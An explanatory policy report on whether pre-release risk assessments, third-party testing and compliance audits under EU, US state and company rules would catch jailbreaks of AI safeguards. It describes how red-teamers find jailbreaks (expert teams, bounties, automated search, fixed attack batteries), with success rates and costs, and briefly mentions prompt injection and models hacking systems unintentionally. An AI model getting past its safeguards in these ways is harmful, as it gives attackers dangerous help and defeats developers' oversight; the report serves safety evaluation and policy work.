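# Whether pre-release risk assessments and independent audits would detect jailbreaks of AI safeguards

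## Safeguards, jailbreaks and what it means to detect one

A safeguard is any measure an AI developer takes to stop or limit dangerous uses of its models, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, software that screens its answers, account bans and restricted access. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A risk assessment by the developer or an audit by independent outsiders, done before release, might catch jailbreaks before the public does. Whether these checks work became a pressing question in June 2026, when a US government order over a reported jailbreak led the developer Anthropic to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 three days after release, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

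### The layers of a safeguard system

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, to build a chain of exploits (code that uses software flaws to gain unauthorised access) against a bank's live servers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes the safeguards against such a request.

One of these safeguards is in place before the user types anything. OpenAI reserves its more permissive settings for security professionals it has vetted, and this user is not one of them. Anthropic similarly limits access by offering two products built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and is available only to a small group of trusted partners.

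The request then reaches the model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse this kind of work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

If Sol fails to refuse a request and begins to answer, the next safeguard is classifiers. These are separate automated systems that read requests, outputs or the model's activations (the numerical signals inside the network as it works) and block what looks dangerous. For higher-risk uses of Sol, activation classifiers look for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If they find one, the system pauses the answer while another check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Every conversation also goes through a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags anything to do with biology, chemistry or cybersecurity,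 and a slower reasoning model sorts the flagged answers by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones.

The last layer of safeguards applies to the user's account. Each jailbreak attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the attacker, and repeated attempts can trigger a deeper review, sometimes by a person. OpenAI may then restrict or ban the user.

Any of these layers can miss attacks. On OpenAI's own test examples, the two-stage monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult and borderline examples, so these figures do not measure the share of real attacks that get through. Catching more attacks means blocking more innocent work. Anthropic prohibits some cyber requests outright and treats others as benign. Between these lies "dual use", meaning work that serves both attackers and defenders, which the company divides into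 high-risk and low-risk. It sets Fable 5's classifiers to block prohibited requests, high-risk dual use and, as a safety margin, a large part of low-risk dual use, so they also block some legitimate requests.

Developers call this arrangement defence in depth, meaning that they layer several imperfect safeguards so that getting past one is not enough to cause harm. Multiplying the layers' failure rates does not give a reliable measure of their combined strength. If Sol lets through 41% of jailbreak requests and the monitor misses 19.4% of cyber cases, multiplication suggests that about 8% would pass both, but the two figures come from different test sets. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, whereas a good jailbreak makes them more likely to fail together. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make joint failures rarer.

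Attacking the whole stack is more informative. OpenAI took the best jailbreak from its automated search and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded 83.0% of the time, against 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, success fell to 10.0%. It fell to zero after OpenAI added further mitigations, though that result applies only to this attack.

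### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to comply with a wide range of prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's safeguard testing with the leading developers, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, as opposed to a single toxic remark.

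The breadth of a jailbreak matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange has to put in much more effort as the attack goes on, and the quality of the model's work falls. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about others. This reasoning is sound for long campaigns but weaker when a single answer can do the damage. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for such cases by allowing a high rating for a narrow technique if it yields, for example, an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

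Some jailbreaks have little effect. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor when it unblocks only requests in the safety margin, which were probably harmless. The useful measure is capability gain, or uplift, which is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available.

Organisations differ on what makes a jailbreak universal rather than narrow. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft rating framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, its top mark for scope goes to a jailbreak that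 works, without specific redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. A technique that succeeds half the time across several such categories could therefore get the Forum's top mark for scope without counting as universal under FAR.AI's definition. The difference would matter little to an attacker who can try again. Testers who report finding "no universal jailbreak" therefore need to define the term.

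### Risk assessment, testing and audit

Public discussion often runs together three activities that produce different kinds of evidence.

A pre-release risk assessment is the developer's own documented judgement of what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards suffice. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group and the decision to release. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an assessment has to answer separately what the model could do with no safeguards and whether the safeguards work. In its case study, which used models that are now old, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, so a capability test alone would have rated them about equally risky. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous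 requests, however, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

In third-party testing, outsiders attack or measure the model itself. Much of this is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system's safeguards fail. Developers also red-team their own models. Four private firms spent more than a month testing GPT-5.6. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also spent more than a month on it, over several rounds. UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). What testers can see makes a large difference. Black-box testers see only what a user sees, while grey-box testers also see some internals. For example, OpenAI gave UK AISI the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

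A third-party audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and may include testing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it, and assessment as either or both. The audits it proposes combine verification and evaluation, and rely on deep access to information that companies do not publish.

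Auditing a developer's claim about its safeguards is different from testing them for jailbreaks. For example, OpenAI states that it mitigated every finding from the four private firms before launch. An auditor could confirm this by checking the firms' reports and the engineering records and rerunning each attack. Even if the claim were entirely true, a jailbreak that none of the firms had found could still work. An audit could detect it only by including tests for new jailbreaks or drawing on someone else's tests.

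### Four meanings of "detect"

In the weakest sense, detecting a jailbreak means showing that one exists. Skilled testers nearly always manage this. Davies reports that his team succeeded against every leading model it had tested, though the work was getting much harder, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust. A regulator should therefore assume that jailbreaks exist, and learns little when a tester finds one. A failure to find one can reflect the tester's methods and access as well as the strength of the safeguards. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, in the week after its launch, and found none. OpenAI had by then worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, which may explain part of the difference. But the FAR.AI team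 also used only fixed, widely accessible techniques, leaving out methods that adapt to the model's responses, and it did not have UK AISI's view of the internals.

Finding a particular jailbreak is harder, and it is what people mean when they ask whether an audit "would have caught" a case from the news. The chance of success depends on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a jailbreak of a given kind when one exists. For an exact technique, sensitivity can be very low. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 known building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, and ran a random sample of 1,000. If every combination was equally likely to be selected, any given one had about a one in 100,000 chance of being tested. Testers are far more likely to detect a family of jailbreaks, since finding one member is enough to alert the developer to the rest.

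The public would most like an audit to certify that it has found all the serious jailbreaks, but no current method can do that. The full range of possible attacks is unknown, so testers cannot tell when their search is complete. Staff from the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic red-teamed Fable 5 for thousands of hours in total before its launch and found no universal jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic nonetheless says that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. UK AISI likewise expects further work on GPT-5.6 to turn up jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI has already addressed. A headline that an audit "detected jailbreaks" can therefore be accurate even if the audit did not find all the serious ones.

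In its last sense, detecting a jailbreak means estimating how hard the next one is to find, without trying to find them all. The FAR.AI team estimated that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could give only a statistical lower bound, an estimated $14,000 according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, instead reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For chemical misuse in November 2026, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the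 first model and 12 on the second.

Estimates of how hard a model is to jailbreak seem to be the most useful product of testing, because they allow comparison between models and over time. But they depend heavily on which attacker the testers assume. Random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 from 1,000 candidates (6%), while candidates put together by experts produced 385 from 500 (77%). An estimate based on random search may therefore be far off for a skilled attacker, and Timm and colleagues say that withstanding their tests does not guarantee security.

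### From detection to prevention

Detection alone protects nobody. For a rule to stop a given jailbreak before the public meets it, four things have to happen in sequence. The rule must cover the system, a tester must find the jailbreak, someone with authority must judge it serious, and the developer must fix it or somebody must block the release. In symbols:

P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(found | covered) × P(judged serious | found) × P(fixed or blocked | judged serious)

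The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition takes the earlier steps as already achieved. Sensitivity enters at the second factor.

If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of success, the regime would stop only about 41% of the jailbreaks it exists to stop (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the probabilities for any real regime. Perfect testers would raise the total only to 51% if the other steps stayed at 80%. To stop nine in ten jailbreaks, every step would have to succeed about 97% of the time. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a rule that covers half of the relevant systems stops at most half of the jailbreaks, however good the audits are.

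Mundane problems can also keep news of a discovered jailbreak from the person who would judge its seriousness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers who find one lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

The formula ignores the possibility that a fix for one jailbreak also blocks related ones that nobody had found, which would make the true chance of stopping a jailbreak higher. It also covers only one jailbreak at a time, and a model may have several, which makes the chance of stopping all of them lower. With three serious jailbreaks and a 41% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all three would be about 7% if the outcomes were independent. They probably are not, since testers who find one jailbreak tend to look for similar ones,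 so 7% is likely too low.

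## What laws and company policies require before release

Coverage is the first factor in that chain. A rule can fail to cover a model's safeguards because it doesn't apply to the model, or because it applies but doesn't require anyone to attack the safeguards. By late 2026 the European Union required developers of the most capable models to have their safeguards attacked in testing. American state laws mostly required developers to write down their safety practices and follow them, and the federal arrangements were voluntary. None of these regimes required developers to get government permission before releasing a model.

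### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they carry "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs), and the European Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing (red-teaming). It does not specify how much effort the testers must make or who they should be.

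Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) filled in much of the detail in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission had appointed them to lead drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, they call the Code a voluntary tool that offers one way to meet the Act's obligations. A developer who does not sign must still satisfy Article 55 another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

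A company that signs must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the drafters give jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. The company must test the safeguards under that pressure, using techniques that are at least state of the art. The more the case for release relies on the safeguards, the more thorough the testing must be. For example, a developer may test safeguards lightly if it can show that its model is too weak to help with a biological weapon, but must test them thoroughly if it concedes that the model could help and relies on classifiers to prevent it.

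The Code also requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios. They should have enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, roughly the time UK AISI and the four private firms each spent on GPT-5.6.

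Signatories must normally use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. A company is exempt if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of external evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

A wider exemption applies to models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The developer must also know of no difference, in the safeguards or elsewhere, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. This is a weak test for jailbreaks, because capability benchmarks would not reveal that a new model's cheaper classifier is easier to get past, and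 the condition on safeguards covers only differences the developer knows about. A model could therefore be exempted from outside testing even though its safeguards had weakened without anyone noticing.

The appendix that requires adversarial testing also covers the outside evaluators, but it doesn't clearly require developers to have them attack the safeguards. A signatory could plausibly have its own staff do this and ask the outsiders only to measure what the model can do.

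If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company makes this decision itself, using its own criteria, but it must include a safety margin that allows for people getting round its safeguards. The company sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days after release.

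The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore have experts attack a model's safeguards, but the Act does not require it to do so for every model, or before a model is released.

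### State laws in the United States

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest models, and a year later he signed a narrower, less strict successor, SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

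These large developers must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework", according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the framework must describe how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The company must also publish a transparency report on each new model, covering its risk-assessment results, any third-party evaluations and its mitigations. It can release this report at the same time as the model.

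SB 53 does not generally require developers to test a model's safeguards by attacking them. A developer has to describe its approach to testing in a framework and then follow it. If it promises red-teaming and skips it, it breaks the law, and the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises only a review by senior staff can comply without any red-teaming. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the statute with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It leaves policymakers with the question of whether rules centred on disclosure deal adequately with catastrophic risk. For jailbreaks the doubt seems justified, since a company can't disclose jailbreaks that nobody has looked for.

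New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in amended form on 1 January 2027, uses the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law Illinois adopted next does too, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer complies with its own framework.

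Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider this a significant step beyond the other two states. The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin only on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

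According to MS Law Group, the auditor must establish whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials. A summary and a redacted report become public within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft, and violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Separately, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, each large developer's transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could meet this requirement by reporting that it used none.

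Two California bills from 2025 deal with outside checks on AI, but neither would itself require a frontier developer to have its safeguards tested with attacks. SB 813, as introduced, would let private bodies certify developers who volunteered, giving them some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. In July 2026, DLA Piper still described the Illinois act as the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

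### The federal order and the White House accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directs federal agencies to create a process through which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners (A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, 2026). Participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026), and the order expressly rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

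The framework that the agencies drew up determines whether anyone attacks the safeguards during those 30 days. In early September a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) was still asking the president to publish it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggested that the reviews may build on the voluntary agreements under which CAISI already tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. US government staff red-teamed Fable 5 before its launch, so such a review can include attacks on safeguards. A developer can also decline to take part, and the order provides no way to stop a release. The government still intervened over Fable 5 later the same month, after the model was public.

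The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed in late September, is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports.

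The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of models that misbehave by themselves, rather than users who jailbreak them. The accord's first layer covers models' capabilities and alignment, and preventing them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". The external auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could count safeguards against users among those controls and test them by attacking them, but could also just read the company's records. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. The four commitments also set no deadline tied to a model's release.

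One bill before Congress would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. Congress had not passed this or the related bills by early December 2026, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the legislative outlook as an uphill battle.

### The companies' own release conditions

Because the state laws enforce what developers promise, the companies' frameworks matter more than voluntary documents usually would.

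Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a dangerous model. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others pressed ahead, the world could be less safe. That may be true, but the commitment is now weakest under strong competition, when a developer is also most tempted to release a model with doubtful safeguards. The new version relies more on published plans and regular risk reports. Testing has continued, with thousands of hours of red-teaming on Fable 5. But if testers find a serious jailbreak that nobody can fix in time, the policy might no longer require a pause.

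The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability. Before release, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, safeguards are also required during development. The Safety Advisory Group advises, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

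Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model can go on general release only after a corporate governance body accepts the argument.

All three companies thus judge the remaining risk before releasing a model, and a known jailbreak does not automatically block release. This is reasonable, since a ban on releasing any model that can be jailbroken would probably prevent every release. But the companies also decide how much risk is acceptable, and they can revise their frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

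| Regime | What triggers it | Who checks | Must anyone attack the safeguards? | When | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer; usually outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission if it chooses | Yes | Before release, and before material changes under the Code | Signatory must withhold, restrict or fix; Commission can seek a recall and impose fines |
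| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Developer | Only if its framework promises this | Report due by release | Civil penalties for breaches |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Developer | Only if its framework promises this | Report due by release | Civil penalties for breaches |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Developer; independent auditor from 2028 | Only if its framework promises this | Report before release; audit once a year | Public audit summary; civil penalties for breaches |
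| Executive order of June 2026 | Developer volunteers | Federal agencies | Unclear, with the framework still unpublished in early September | Up to 30 days before wider sharing | No power to block release |
| White House accord | Six companies signed | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Not specified | No link to release | Company fixes the problem |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Capability levels set by each company | Company staff, often with outside testers | Yes in practice, to the company's own standard | Before release | Company decides whether to fix, restrict, delay or release |

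### How a compliance audit can pass a model that is easy to jailbreak

A developer's framework might require five employees to attack each new model for two weeks and log what they find. Engineers would then have to fix whatever a review board rates as serious, and the board would have to approve the release. After checking the logs, engineering records and board minutes, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer complied, even if a hobbyist had posted a universal jailbreak that none of the five employees tried. The developer would still be in compliance because the framework commits it only to following this procedure.

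The framework might also set a low standard, such as requiring a model to refuse 95% of a fixed list of dangerous requests written in plain language without disguise. A model could meet that standard and still be cheap to jailbreak. Even Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak, could pass a compliance audit if its developer had promised nothing about resisting deliberate attacks. A company that concentrates on universal jailbreaks, as OpenAI does, may also leave a known narrow jailbreak unfixed without breaking any commitment.

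Auditing companies against standards they wrote themselves encourages them to write vague ones, unless a regulator sets a minimum. If a developer promises that no expert will find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours, a failure is much easier to show than if it promises only "appropriate testing". The EU Code partly sets such a minimum by requiring state-of-the-art techniques and robustness to jailbreaking, whatever the company's framework contains, although companies and regulators could easily disagree about what counts as "sufficiently robust".

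The Illinois act may have more force than this suggests. Cooley (2026) sees it as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. To decide whether internal controls work, an auditor might reasonably rerun some of the developer's attacks, much as financial auditors repeat a sample of a client's checks. This would expose a fix that had never worked, but probably not a jailbreak that nobody had tried. An auditor could treat thin red-teaming as a "material gap", but would need an outside standard for how much is enough.

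A compliance audit can still catch a developer who skipped the promised tests, concealed a finding or released a model with a serious jailbreak unfixed. It mostly raises the chance that someone fixes a jailbreak after testers find it. It raises the chance of finding one only indirectly, by making sure the promised tests take place.

### What falls outside the rules

**Releases between audits.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and by November Gray Swan was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. An annual audit would reach most such models months after launch. If releases fall evenly through the year, the average wait for the next audit is six months. By comparison, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 after three days. The delay matters much more for finding a jailbreak before the public does than for checking a company's procedures, which carry over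 from one model to the next. Models released in 2027 may have no Illinois audit while they are new.

**Changes to safeguards.** Developers can change a classifier or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything) without retraining the model. They might tighten a classifier after someone reports a jailbreak, or loosen it after customers complain that the model refuses legitimate work. The state laws require a new transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, but it is doubtful whether changing a separate classifier counts as a substantial modification.

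The EU Code (Samwald et al.) deals with this better. It treats the same model with different safeguards as a different version when assessing risk. A company that has signed the Code must update its report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must complete a full reassessment before users get the change. However, the company initially decides whether a change is material, and a series of small adjustments might never seem to qualify. If the cause is outside the company's control, such as a newly published jailbreak, the company only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

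A model that can only answer questions may, within months, be able to browse the web, run code and control other software. Each new feature gives attackers another route in and makes a successful jailbreak more useful to them. The Code lists new tools and integrations among the reasons to update a report. But its safety chapter covers models, not the products companies build around them, and signatories have to consider those products only as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Another company might connect the model to something its developer never expected.

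**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Account bans and the developer's monitoring do not apply to a downloaded copy, and a user can leave out any classifiers. The refusal training remains, but further training can remove it. The Code requires the original developer to consider such attacks and to choose safeguards that suit the way it distributes the model. The rules are less likely to cover the person who removes the safeguards. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The heavier duties in the state laws would seldom apply either, because few people who do this would meet the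 $500 million revenue threshold.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Training methods keep improving, so models below a fixed computing threshold become more capable each year. A revenue threshold can also miss a young company that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers.

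**Less than catastrophic harm.** SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The EU Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, including sexual images of children and of people who did not consent, but must act only on those they judge to be systemic. A jailbreak that helps one person defraud or harass another could therefore attract wide publicity without falling under the main duties of any of these laws.

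## How testers search for jailbreaks and what they find

A rule that requires developers to attack their own safeguards doesn't settle how they should search for jailbreaks, and the method can determine whether they find any. For example, UK AISI's search found a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI's did not.

Testers mostly rely on expert teams, paid bounties, automated search or fixed batteries of known attacks.

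### Expert teams

An expert team starts with access to the model, a list of requests the model should refuse, and a deadline. The team tries an attack, watches how the safeguards respond, and adjusts. It usually stops when time runs out, and the deadline depends more on the launch date than on how much is left to search.

The four private firms that tested GPT-5.6 received access on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI published the system card on 9 July. They used human experts and automated tools, and concentrated on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI counted a technique as universal if it produced prohibited output on multiple examples, graded against set criteria for cyber and biological risks. This standard is fairly easy to meet, and OpenAI used it only as a first filter before trying the techniques on longer tests such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known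 flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI gave the highest priority to jailbreaks that keep working over long tasks like these.

The system card doesn't report how many jailbreaks the firms found or how long each took to find. Finding three jailbreaks in five weeks of work would suggest much stronger safeguards than finding three hundred.

The firms had worked with OpenAI over many launches, so they knew the company's rules and safeguards and could build on attacks from earlier models. But testers probably return to what worked last time, so a stable group may keep the same blind spots from one model to the next. A team that looks for universal jailbreaks will also tend to overlook narrow ones.

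Expert teams can also measure how often safeguards detect an attack. OpenAI wrote four scenarios involving novel biological threats and shared them with selected outsiders, whose input led to six test tasks. When red-teamers attempted the tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts, which OpenAI describes as an early figure. That rate is encouraging for a threat that takes many steps, but it counts prompts, so it doesn't show whether any red-teamer found a reusable technique.

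### Paid bounties

The organiser of a bounty programme offers money to outsiders who can break the safeguards. It supplies the target, the prohibited requests and a definition of success, and the search ends on a set date or when somebody claims the prize.

A few hundred strangers searching for jailbreaks will try a wider variety of attacks than a team of five would. If they see only what a customer sees, their results are also better evidence of what ordinary attackers could find than results from testers with inside access.

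The organiser of a jailbreak competition can't control how hard participants try. Many may spend only an evening on it, so a large number of participants can make the search look more thorough than it was. Someone with a very good jailbreak might not submit it, especially if it is worth more than the prize. If only a universal jailbreak earns money, participants also have little reason to report a narrow or unreliable one, even though the developer would want to know about it.

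### Automated search

In automated search, a program generates attacks, scores the results and uses the scores to produce better attacks. The search needs a lot of computing power and a way to judge success without a person reading every answer. It stops when the budget runs out or the scores stop improving.

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, or about 80 years on a single chip. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would cost roughly $1 million.

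This search produced the jailbreak whose success rate on CyberGym fell from 10.0% to zero after OpenAI's fixes. CyberGym is a demanding test because the jailbreak has to keep working across hundreds of steps, in which the model runs programs and reads the results, and must leave the model competent enough to finish the task.

A program of this kind finds only what its scoring rewards, so it gets no signal on types of harmful task that nobody can check automatically. Programs can also be much better at one kind of attack than another. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, is trained by practising against other models. OpenAI says it is particularly strong at prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. A tester can't assume that a program good at prompt injection will be equally good at finding universal jailbreaks.

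The published result doesn't show whether the testers found one effective jailbreak or dozens of similar strength, or whether the later fixes stopped any others.

### Fixed batteries and FAR.AI's comparison

A fixed battery is a set of attacks that testers choose in advance and run the same way against every model, stopping when they have run them all. Testers can easily compare models and repeat the test after an update, but the test can't reveal a jailbreak that isn't in the set.

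For FAR.AI's comparison, Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 building blocks from published research, public code, and the forums and chat servers where people trade jailbreaks. They reworked most of them because developers tend to patch the exact attacks that circulate widely. They then generated 1,000 random combinations, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

They tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of their five domains. Half were technical requests for information that was itself dangerous, and the rest were more general and plainly malicious. A jailbroken DeepSeek model drafted most of them. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and disagreed somewhat about the chemistry and explosives requests, where legitimate and harmful work overlap more.

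Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team tested in three stages:

1. Each attack faced 8 requests per domain and had to succeed on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests per domain, again with a pass mark of half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

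The first stage saves a lot of money and rarely discards an effective jailbreak. If attempts are independent, a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing this stage.

| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks that were universal (of 500) | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
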